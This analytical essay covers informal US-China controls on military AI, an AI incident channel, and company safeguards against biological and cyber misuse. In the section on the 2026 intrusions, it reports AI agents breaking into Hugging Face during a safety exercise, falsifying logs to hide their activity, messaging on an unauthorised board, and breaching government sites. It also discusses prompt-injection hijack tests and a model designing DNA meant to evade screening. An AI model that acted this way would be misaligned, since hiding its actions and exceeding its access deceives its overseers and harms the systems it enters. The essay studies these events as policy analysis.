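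How a state behaves once it has more reason to break a limit is even more revealing. In 1985 a new missile submarine was about to put the United States over one of the SALT II limits, so Reagan decided to dismantle an older submarine to stay within it. The older submarine was less valuable but still had military use, and he gave it up for a treaty that he had criticised and that the Senate had never approved. This was a real but modest sacrifice, and he abandoned the limits the following year.

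How a government responds when a rival breaks a rule can also show why that government was complying. If it quickly stops complying too, it was probably giving something up on the expectation that the rival would do the same. If it carries on as before, it may never have wanted to do what the rule forbids. To test whether Australia Group members give anything up, researchers could look for refused sales where the buyer was willing to pay, the exporter wanted the contract and national law would have allowed the sale without the group's lists.

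Much of this evidence becomes public only after a long delay, if at all. Researchers can judge the Soviet response in 1991 partly because they now have Chernyaev's diary and internal government papers. To learn whether an army has held back a useful AI system, an outsider would need similar records of what the army had built, what its commanders wanted and who refused them.

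## Human control of weapons and warnings of AI incidents

Historians may one day have such records for the promises the United States and China have made about their military use of AI. For now, outsiders have to judge those promises by their wording and by what each government would gain from ignoring them.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement clearly rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but it is much less clear about what happens before a launch.

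The statement doesn't define human control. A president who spends an hour with advisers has more control than one who has six minutes to accept or reject a computer's recommendation, but a human decides in both cases. The statement also leaves out the systems that inform the decision, such as software that reports an incoming attack, estimates its size and suggests a response. If that software falsely reports an attack, a human could order a launch in response.

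Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a warning system falsely reports an attack once in 20 years. If the officers who receive the reports reject 95 per cent of false alarms, a false alarm will lead to a launch once in 400 years on average. If they have come to trust the system and reject only half, it will happen once in 40 years. A human decides in both cases, but mistaken launches happen ten times as often in the second.

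The two governments did not agree on any way to check the pledge. Armies guard the details of nuclear command closely, and a satellite can't show whether a launch order still needs a person. The pledge therefore fails to meet one of the five conditions that favour informal control, which is that others can see a breach.

It largely meets the other four. A mistaken launch would probably bring retaliation, so the state that made the mistake would suffer too. Few governments have nuclear weapons. The basic line is simple, even if its edges are vague. And leaders give up little by keeping such an important decision for themselves, although a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack might see some value in automatic retaliation.

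The pledge requires so little that its survival is weak evidence that informal controls can restrain anyone. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right that each government wanted to keep humans in charge anyway, the pledge may matter mainly in the future, if a general wants to automate part of the launch process. The general would probably argue that the other side is about to do the same, and the pledge would make that argument a little less convincing.

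### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent described their understanding on military AI in a CNBC interview. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. He then spoke only of "major military actions".

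The first rule would cover a drone's choice of target and an automatic gun that fires at incoming missiles, while the second might allow both if a person had approved the operation they were part of. The US government has not explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike, a question raised in Centrum.cz's Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

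The Chinese account is more general, covering all AI without mentioning armed forces. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's advice, not as something the two leaders agreed.

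The Chinese account does not contradict Bessent, but no written statement released after the talks contained the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) The public evidence for a military pledge therefore comes from the American side. If a Chinese commander later handed an operation to an AI system, Beijing could say it had never promised to keep a human in control, and Washington could say a human had been involved somewhere.

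The understanding would also require more than the nuclear statement did, at least in Bessent's broader version. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Suppose 20 missiles appear 40 kilometres from a ship, each travelling at a kilometre a second. They will arrive in 40 seconds. An officer who needs ten seconds to approve each interception can approve only four. No navy would accept a rule that required approval for each interception, so a workable limit would have to let people authorise automatic defences in advance. The two governments would then need to agree on how far in advance and for which weapons.

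Liao worries that without such limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He expects fatal mistakes to recur until "a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Wilkinson and colleagues hold a similar view, that serious governance needs a crisis. Liao also says that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. Such scenarios would also help negotiators, who could then list specific decisions that a human has to make instead of arguing over the word "major".

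### Why broader rules have attracted less support

Many countries have tried to write general rules for military AI, including through the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, where governments discuss principles for using AI in their armed forces. The United States and China, the two states whose restraint matters most, did not sign the 2026 summit's declaration.

Countries could also negotiate limits on AI weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its members have talked for more than a decade about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human supervision. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted formal negotiations on a binding agreement to start in 2026. Before a week-long meeting in Geneva that November, Brazil, Austria,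 Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting such negotiations.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons ended before dawn on 21 November, two days after Trump and Xi met. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted such rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia for blocking formal negotiations. Russia's procedural objections had already forced some official sessions to be cancelled, according to diplomats quoted in InfoCom's *Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026).

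The meeting's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the result an important achievement for a deeply divided world. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, thought people could see it as either a partial success or a partial failure. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year".

One obstacle is that the convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Even if each of the 128 parties had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, and each decided independently, the chance that none would object would be only about 28 per cent. Some observers and former military officers now suggest preparing a separate process that does not need everyone's consent. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines secured a treaty that way in 1997, but the United States, Russia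 and China have never joined it.

A better procedure would not remove the main disagreement, which is about how useful the weapons are. Activists say drones that can strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet in large numbers. An army that expects to fight with them, or against them, gives up a lot by accepting a ban. The conditions for informal control are also harder to meet when the subject is broader.

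| Condition | Nuclear launch | Major military operations | Autonomous weapons in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared loss from a breach | Yes | Sometimes; an error could start a war | Seldom; most of the harm falls on enemy troops and civilians |
| Low forgone benefit | Yes | Partly; commanders want speed | No; they are useful in current wars |
| Clear line | Mostly | No agreed meaning of "major" or "involved" | No; weapons have different degrees of autonomy |
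| Few actors able to cross it | Yes | Two in the pledge, but many armies could | No |
| Visible breach | No | Seldom | Seldom; the same drone may fly with or without an operator |

The week's events in Shenzhen and Geneva suggest that the US government objects less to the principle of human involvement than to rules that others could hold it to. Bessent praised the principle the day before American diplomats settled for two more years of discussion. The two positions are consistent if the Shenzhen understanding lets each army decide what the principle means.

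A narrow pledge is easier to make, but it may prevent less harm. No government is known to have planned to let AI launch nuclear weapons by itself, whereas armies are already developing autonomous weapons and could use them widely within a few years. A rule on autonomous weapons that armies only partly obeyed might therefore save more lives over the next decade than a nuclear pledge that everyone kept. But the nuclear pledge guards against a far larger loss, so it would be worth having even if it made that loss only slightly less likely.

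### The intrusions of 2026

The second control that the United States and China have accepted is an incident channel, through which governments warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks. Neither army has to give up a weapon. The channel became urgent because of events involving AI agents, which carry out tasks online with little human supervision.

In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They did so during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the exercise would score them. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files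 on a board that nobody had authorised, as METR reported in August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*

Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. OpenAI's agents also got into several US government websites, and similar reports about other laboratories followed, according to Veja's Brazilian news report *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

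None of these incidents set the United States against China. In an article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined one that could, in which AI agents accidentally enter sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He wrote that it was unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

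Bessent focused on the channel for AI incidents in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the leaders' September summit in Washington, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Both governments then announced it in writing, in almost the same words. The White House described a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and the Chinese statement described one for "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The channel therefore has firmer public support from both sides than the later understanding on weapons.

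### What a working channel needs

A warning passes through several stages before it can prevent a crisis, and a failure at any of them can make the rest useless.

Nobody can warn of an incident until someone has detected it. The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Beijing might have known about the attack for days before anyone in the United States knew that an American model had carried it out. During that time, Washington couldn't have sent a warning, but Beijing could have used the channel to ask about the attack. Both governments therefore need to be able to use the channel before the facts are certain.

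The company then has to tell its government. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need national systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without a legal duty to report, a company has reasons to wait. A report can damage its reputation, attract regulators and reveal weaknesses to competitors, while most of the benefit of avoiding an international crisis goes to others.

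The two governments then need a threshold for warning each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face intrusion meets Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. The Australian breach would not meet Triolo's because it happened in neither country.

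A low threshold for warnings catches incidents early but could produce so many warnings that officials stop paying attention. If the threshold is high, the warning may come after the damage, when the other government is already deciding how to respond. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should quickly hear about anything that affects nuclear command systems. That suggests a graded threshold, with technical staff handling most warnings and only a few reaching the leaders.

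Each side needs a specific office to receive the message. Triolo expects dedicated technical staff to do this, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The choice affects speed and trust. Treasury Secretary Bessent has led the American side of the AI talks, but whoever answers a warning, at any hour, needs to understand what an AI agent can do and have permission to discuss it.

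The armed forces are setting up another line. Officials from the two defence ministries held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. An AI agent inside a military network could fall under either line. If each office assumed the other was handling it, neither would send a warning.

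Even with an office and a threshold, a government has to decide that a warning is in its interest. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent built by one of its companies has entered a rival's power grid. Admitting this does the government 2 units of harm, through embarrassment and what it reveals about the model. If the government stays silent, there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival traces the agent. If the rival does, there is a 10 per cent chance that it mistakes the intrusion for an attack and retaliates, which does the government 100 units of harm. Silence therefore does 5 units of harm on average, compared with 2 for admitting the intrusion, so a warning that prevents the mistake is worthwhile.

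If the agent had entered an online shop and the loss from retaliation were only 10, the loss from silence would be 0.5 and the government would not report the incident, which may not matter much. But it would also stay silent about the power grid if the chance of discovery fell to 10 per cent, because the loss from silence would then be 1. Even without a penalty for silence, governments have reason to report severe incidents, but they have less reason to report those that the other side is unlikely to discover. Their incentive to warn therefore weakens as agents get better at hiding.

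The rival also has to believe the warning. A government that had attacked on purpose could use the same channel to claim that the attack was an accident. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an intrusion was deliberate. If governments always report accidents, and only a quarter of deliberate attackers would pretend that theirs was one, a warning lowers that estimate to about 10 per cent. If every deliberate attacker would pretend, the estimate stays at 30 per cent.

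A warning is more convincing if it arrives before the rival has noticed anything, or if it includes evidence that an attacker would not want to hand over. The agent's logs are the obvious evidence, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified theirs, so companies would need records that an agent can't alter.

Finally, the sender should follow up by confirming that it has stopped the agents and explaining how to remove anything they left behind. The victim will also want to know how the agents got in, but that explanation could help the victim attack others. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

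EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two days before the Shenzhen meeting that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. No later announcement on either point had been found by early December.

| Step | What the two governments had made public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
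| Detection | No joint standard |
| Company reporting | No joint requirement |
| Threshold | "Serious incidents", without a definition |
| Responsible office | None named |
| Notification | Agreement that a channel should exist, but no procedure |
| Follow-up | Nothing |

The two governments may have agreed on more in private. Some secrecy would make sense, since a hostile state could learn from a published threshold how much it can do without triggering a warning. But companies can't follow a reporting rule they have never seen, so at least part of the system has to become public before it can work.

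### Joint guardrails and the November talks

On 20 November, the day of Bessent's interview, Trump told reporters at the White House that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would therefore "do some joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails would restrict, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply in each country, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). WGCU presents the announcement as a significant change for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win. It adds that he was under pressure at home over a growing number of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

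Earlier that week, Trump had told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He had called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. The situation had been similar in September, when *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described the two governments' first AI dialogue at a time when Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

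The two positions may be compatible. A deal between two presidents gives no vote to the UN, the EU or any middle power, and either president can drop it. Trump may object to international rules mainly because others would help write them. If so, he might accept an informal control with China while opposing a treaty with the same content. A less favourable reading is that he used "guardrails" loosely to describe talks that had already begun, since he named no specific limit.

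Unusually, officials prepared those talks within the trade negotiations. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the first round in September, and the two sides scheduled the next for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which reports a briefing by China's commerce ministry, describes the September round as part of the eighth round of trade consultations.

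It is not clear whether the meeting on 27 November took place, and no outcome has come to light. In prepared remarks reported by ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Three days before the scheduled date, the law scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue should next address what developers have to do before they release a system.

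Placing the dialogue within trade talks gives it senior leaders and frequent meetings, but also exposes it to disputes over tariffs and chips. At a 2024 meeting on AI risks in Geneva, Chinese delegates turned the discussion to export controls, which remain in dispute. A week before the Shenzhen meeting, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, supported dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting high-tech exports. In September the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

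Sceptics can fairly say that none of this has restrained anybody, since neither government has announced that it cancelled a weapon, delayed a model or changed a rule because of the dialogue. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, formerly of the US National Security Council, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows. China is close enough to the US in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation on AI harder. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

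But McGuire also thinks talks can help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but said even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be satisfied if each side explained how it sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the September agreements on regular contact between officials as an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal relationship.

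In an assurance game, this kind of contact can raise each side's confidence in the other, but it could also lower it. A Chinese official who hears about safety one week and reads about new chip controls the next may become less willing to believe the safety message. The case for confidence-building is therefore stronger for the incident channel, which can be useful even between governments that expect each other to race. Both lose if one mistakes an accident for an attack, and preventing that mistake does not require either to slow down.

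For the same reason, a successful channel would be weak evidence that informal controls can limit what governments or companies build. It would show only that rivals can share bad news when silence is more dangerous. Even this kind of sharing is uncertain. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in 2022 and agreed to restore it the next year, but the two sides then used it little. A warning about an embarrassing incident that the other government had not yet discovered would be better evidence that a channel works than another announcement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have to decide what happens to the tariff truce.

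## Biological and cyber misuse: controls run by companies and institutes

An incident channel can limit the damage after an AI system goes wrong. To prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons, governments rely heavily on the private companies that run the strongest models and on those that sell synthetic DNA.

Biological misuse looks well suited to informal control. A pathogen released by an amateur in one country could spread to all the others, and no major government gains if amateurs can make one. Only a few companies have the most capable models, and none of them wants to be the company that helped a terrorist. An American company therefore has reason to refuse such help whatever its Chinese competitors do, whereas in a race to build better models, its reason to show restraint depends on whether they do the same.

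Company controls matter mainly against individuals and small groups, and less against state weapons programmes. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but other governments mostly have to deter a state, according to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026).

### Tests and thresholds

A developer first has to find out whether its model could help an attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September with the models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one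 of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic can't be sure that the model has reached CB-1, but treats it as if it has. Anthropic also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of CB-2.

The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged about 0.22. Anthropic also asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. No expert gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. The model seldom produced new ideas, and some of the figures it gave were guesses.

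Another exercise suggests that the remaining gap may be small. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Teams with a plant disease specialist did only slightly better than the others, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the AI model. But five teams are too few to be conclusive, and protecting crops is a different task from designing a weapon.

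The CB-2 decision therefore depends heavily on human judgement, as MCNAIR notes in an outside review of the evidence. In June, Anthropic had called its decision on the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also writes the threshold itself. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a third-party tracker of company policies, the threshold used to refer to help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing and now refers to replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. A foreign government can't easily check whether a company that sets its own threshold and marks its own tests is being honest.

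### What a laboratory trial found

A model's high score on virology questions doesn't show that a beginner using it could do the work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked without guidance from staff on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

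Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

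The trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to succeed. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also provided a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate steps, so even the successful participants did not show they could complete a real project alone.

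The trial also can't show what newer models would do. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. More accurate models could help beginners more if bad advice contributed to the participants' failure, but might not help much if they failed only because they lacked manual skill. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models has come to light, so Anthropic's decision to treat its models as having reached CB-1 is a precaution, not a response to proof that beginners can now make weapons.

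### Refusals and restricted access

Once a company decides that a model is dangerous, it can train the model to refuse certain requests. It can also run separate programs, called classifiers, that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones as they happen. Anthropic does both and pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards. It also protects the model's parameters against theft, because a thief could run a copy without the classifiers.

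Blocking everything an attacker might ask would also block useful medical research. Anthropic therefore sells Fable 5.1 to the public with strict filters and offers Mythos 5.1 with looser filters to vetted people and organisations. The strictest biology filters cover only its most capable models. The cheaper Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have narrower filters that allow more ordinary research, as Anthropic (2026) explains on its transparency page.

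These restrictions make Anthropic's public product less useful than it could be, and no treaty requires them, which is some evidence that informal controls can make a company give something up. But Anthropic's safety procedures also serve to meet legal obligations in California and the European Union, so the restrictions may not be entirely voluntary. Even with them in place, Anthropic describes the remaining risk of catastrophe from known weapons as low but not negligible.

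### What companies and institutes share

Companies can learn from each other's failures if they hear about them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues, and every developer can read the published results. The British and American testing institutes and the security company Gray Swan created a common test of whether hidden instructions in a web page or email can hijack an AI agent. An attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 83.2 per cent for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 7.1 per cent for Haiku 5.5. The results also cover three Chinese models, so anyone can compare developers in different countries.

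Governments and companies find it harder to share results about weapons, because a detailed account of how a model helped somebody design a pathogen would help attackers as well as other testers. The international network of institutes has therefore made more visible progress on testing methods than on exchanging dangerous findings. China is outside the network, and even Britain's institute spent part of 2026 without early access to American models.

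Britain has also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The companies are mainly contributing computing credits, technical help and access to their models, which probably cost them less than the stated value. The lab will initially work on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments, which would be useful whether a pathogen came from an attacker, an accident or nature.

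### Screening orders for DNA

A genetic sequence designed with AI can't infect anyone until somebody makes the DNA. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can therefore stop an attacker, whichever AI model the attacker used. They compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA used to be voluntary in the United States. On 5 November 2026 the government announced that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen orders and customers. The requirement takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science.

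Researchers quoted by 王 welcomed the policy but pointed out gaps. It applies only to federally funded researchers in the United States, and it leaves out very short sequences and machines already in laboratories. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that people can alter a pathogen without making its DNA from scratch. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could use an existing text to extend screening to buyers the policy doesn't cover.

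Partial coverage is a serious weakness because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out the funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and 90 per cent of those recognised a given dangerous order, 72 per cent of suppliers would stop it. An attacker who chose a supplier at random would probably fail, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen would succeed every time. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through.

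Better AI could weaken screening too. Anthropic tests whether its models can design DNA fragments that pass screening and still assemble into a dangerous virus. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, though Anthropic doubts that the test shows whether the designs would work in reality.

Screening may spread across borders without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, notes parallel efforts under way in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep American customers. This incentive doesn't require governments to trust each other, but it is weaker for suppliers that sell mostly within China or to buyers who prefer not to be screened.

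### Open-weight models and Chinese developers

Filters and vetted access work only while a company controls the model. Users of an open-weight model can remove its refusals and run it without classifiers. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. If that held for biology, an open-weight model could match Fable 5.1 by around January 2027, before the new American screening policy takes full effect in October 2027. But the estimate is for general ability, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

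The number of actors who have to show restraint grows soon after each advance. If five companies withhold a dangerous capability and a sixth releases it, the five have only delayed its spread. A delay of a few months can still be valuable if governments use it to improve screening or stockpile vaccines.

Small specialised models make the problem worse. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute said in August that models trained on genomes had helped design 16 working viruses, which infect bacteria, not people. Such models need far less computing power than a frontier chatbot, so a rule for the largest developers could miss them. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) warns that no single safeguard is enough and proposes several layers of defence.

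These controls depend heavily on Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Researchers in China study the same dangers. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework with tests of Chinese and Western models. The laboratory found that no model had crossed its "red lines", but could not rule out that most had passed its early-warning level for biological and chemical risks. Beijing has its own safety institute. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the developer MiniMax contributed to the report by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh.

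It is less clear what Chinese developers would do after a bad result. The government has issued two versions of an AI safety framework, but the legal measures that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh mention as examples concern the labelling and safety assessment of AI-generated content. No report from a Chinese company is known to set a biological threshold and describe restrictions for models above it. Companies may test more than they publish, but tests kept private can't reassure foreign governments.

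### Why cyber misuse is harder

Anthropic restricts its models' hacking abilities in much the same way as their biological ones. Mythos 5.1 is better at hacking than any earlier model the company has released, and only vetted users can access it directly. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, because defenders need to find them, but its filters block many riskier requests and, by Anthropic's account, some harmless ones.

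The filters matter because training a model to refuse isn't enough. Anthropic gave its models 61 coding requests that break its rules, such as writing malicious software, and repeated each one ten times with the extra safeguards off. Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5 per cent and Opus 5.5, a newer model on general release, refused 81 per cent. An attacker who can try again would eventually get some help from either model.

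Governments have less reason to support limits on hacking than limits on pathogens. An engineered disease could spread to the attacker's own citizens and kill them, while a country can use hacking tools to steal a rival's secrets or prepare to disable its power grid with much less danger to itself. Intelligence agencies and armed forces therefore want the hacking abilities that companies are trying to keep from criminals.

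As capable AI models spread to criminals, governments may become more willing to fix software flaws, even if they still want offensive tools of their own. Suppose a model finds a flaw in software used in both the United States and China. In this hypothetical example, a government's spies gain 5 if it keeps the flaw secret, but the country loses 10 if criminals find the flaw before anyone fixes it. If the chance of that is 20 per cent, the expected loss is 2, so the government keeps the secret. At 60 per cent, the expected loss is 6, so the government does better to have the flaw fixed.

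| Condition | Amateurs making pathogens | Criminal hacking | State hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared loss from a breach | Yes; disease crosses borders | Often; some states tolerate gangs that attack only foreigners | Seldom; the attacker usually gains |
| Low forgone benefit | Mostly; some researchers lose access | Partly; defenders need similar skills | No |
| Clear line | Mostly | Partly; finding a flaw can be attack or defence | Disputed; spying and preparing for sabotage look alike |
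| Few actors able to cross it | For now; open-weight models add more | No | No; many states can |
| Visible breach | Seldom before an outbreak | Often, though the culprit may stay hidden | Often late or never |

Cooperation against criminals is therefore more realistic than a ban on cyber operations by states. Bessent's proposed protocol to keep powerful models from "non-state actors" would fit that limited aim, as would sharing warnings about new criminal tools. But states sometimes use criminals as cover, and a victim may not know at first whether the attacker is a gang, an intelligence service or an AI agent acting outside its instructions. In 2015 the United States and China tried a different distinction, between spying for commercial advantage and other spying, which also left most state operations unrestricted.

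### Whether company controls amount to international governance

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Each company would define the level at which a risk became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies therefore committed to a similar procedure, but each chose its own thresholds and no outside body could enforce them. Anthropic has since withdrawn its own pledge to pause.

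The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 adds promises about internal controls and outside auditors, but only from American companies. Auditors could make those companies' claims about dangerous abilities easier to believe, including abroad, if they published enough of their findings.

A further weakness is that each company plans mainly for its own models. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that company policies concentrate on preventing harm and say little about who should do what when prevention fails. If an attacker used one company's model to plan an attack and another's to carry it out, each company might see only part of the plan, and neither would know how the other intended to respond. Companies tend to do too little joint preparation because the company that pays for it shares the benefits with the whole industry.

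Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for particular scenarios. Each plan would state what would trigger action and what resources the filer would commit. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. The proposal rests partly on experiments about climate change, in which cooperation collapsed when people did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, even if they all preferred to cooperate. Raj Panjabi, in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), also calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis, arguing that voluntary safeguards are not enough.

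Sharing plans could help attackers as well as partners, so DNA suppliers might prefer to keep some of their practices secret. Mengesha's registry could limit access to the filings, but that would be hard to arrange between the United States and China, because a file describing how an American power company would respond to an AI-assisted attack would also interest the Chinese military.

Conditional promises can also make developers less careful. Anthropic has proposed that a developer could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed the same threshold without them. Mengesha welcomes the rule's clear, conditional form but points out that it relaxes restraint instead of improving the response to harm. A single developer that passed the threshold without safeguards could give all the others a reason to lower theirs.

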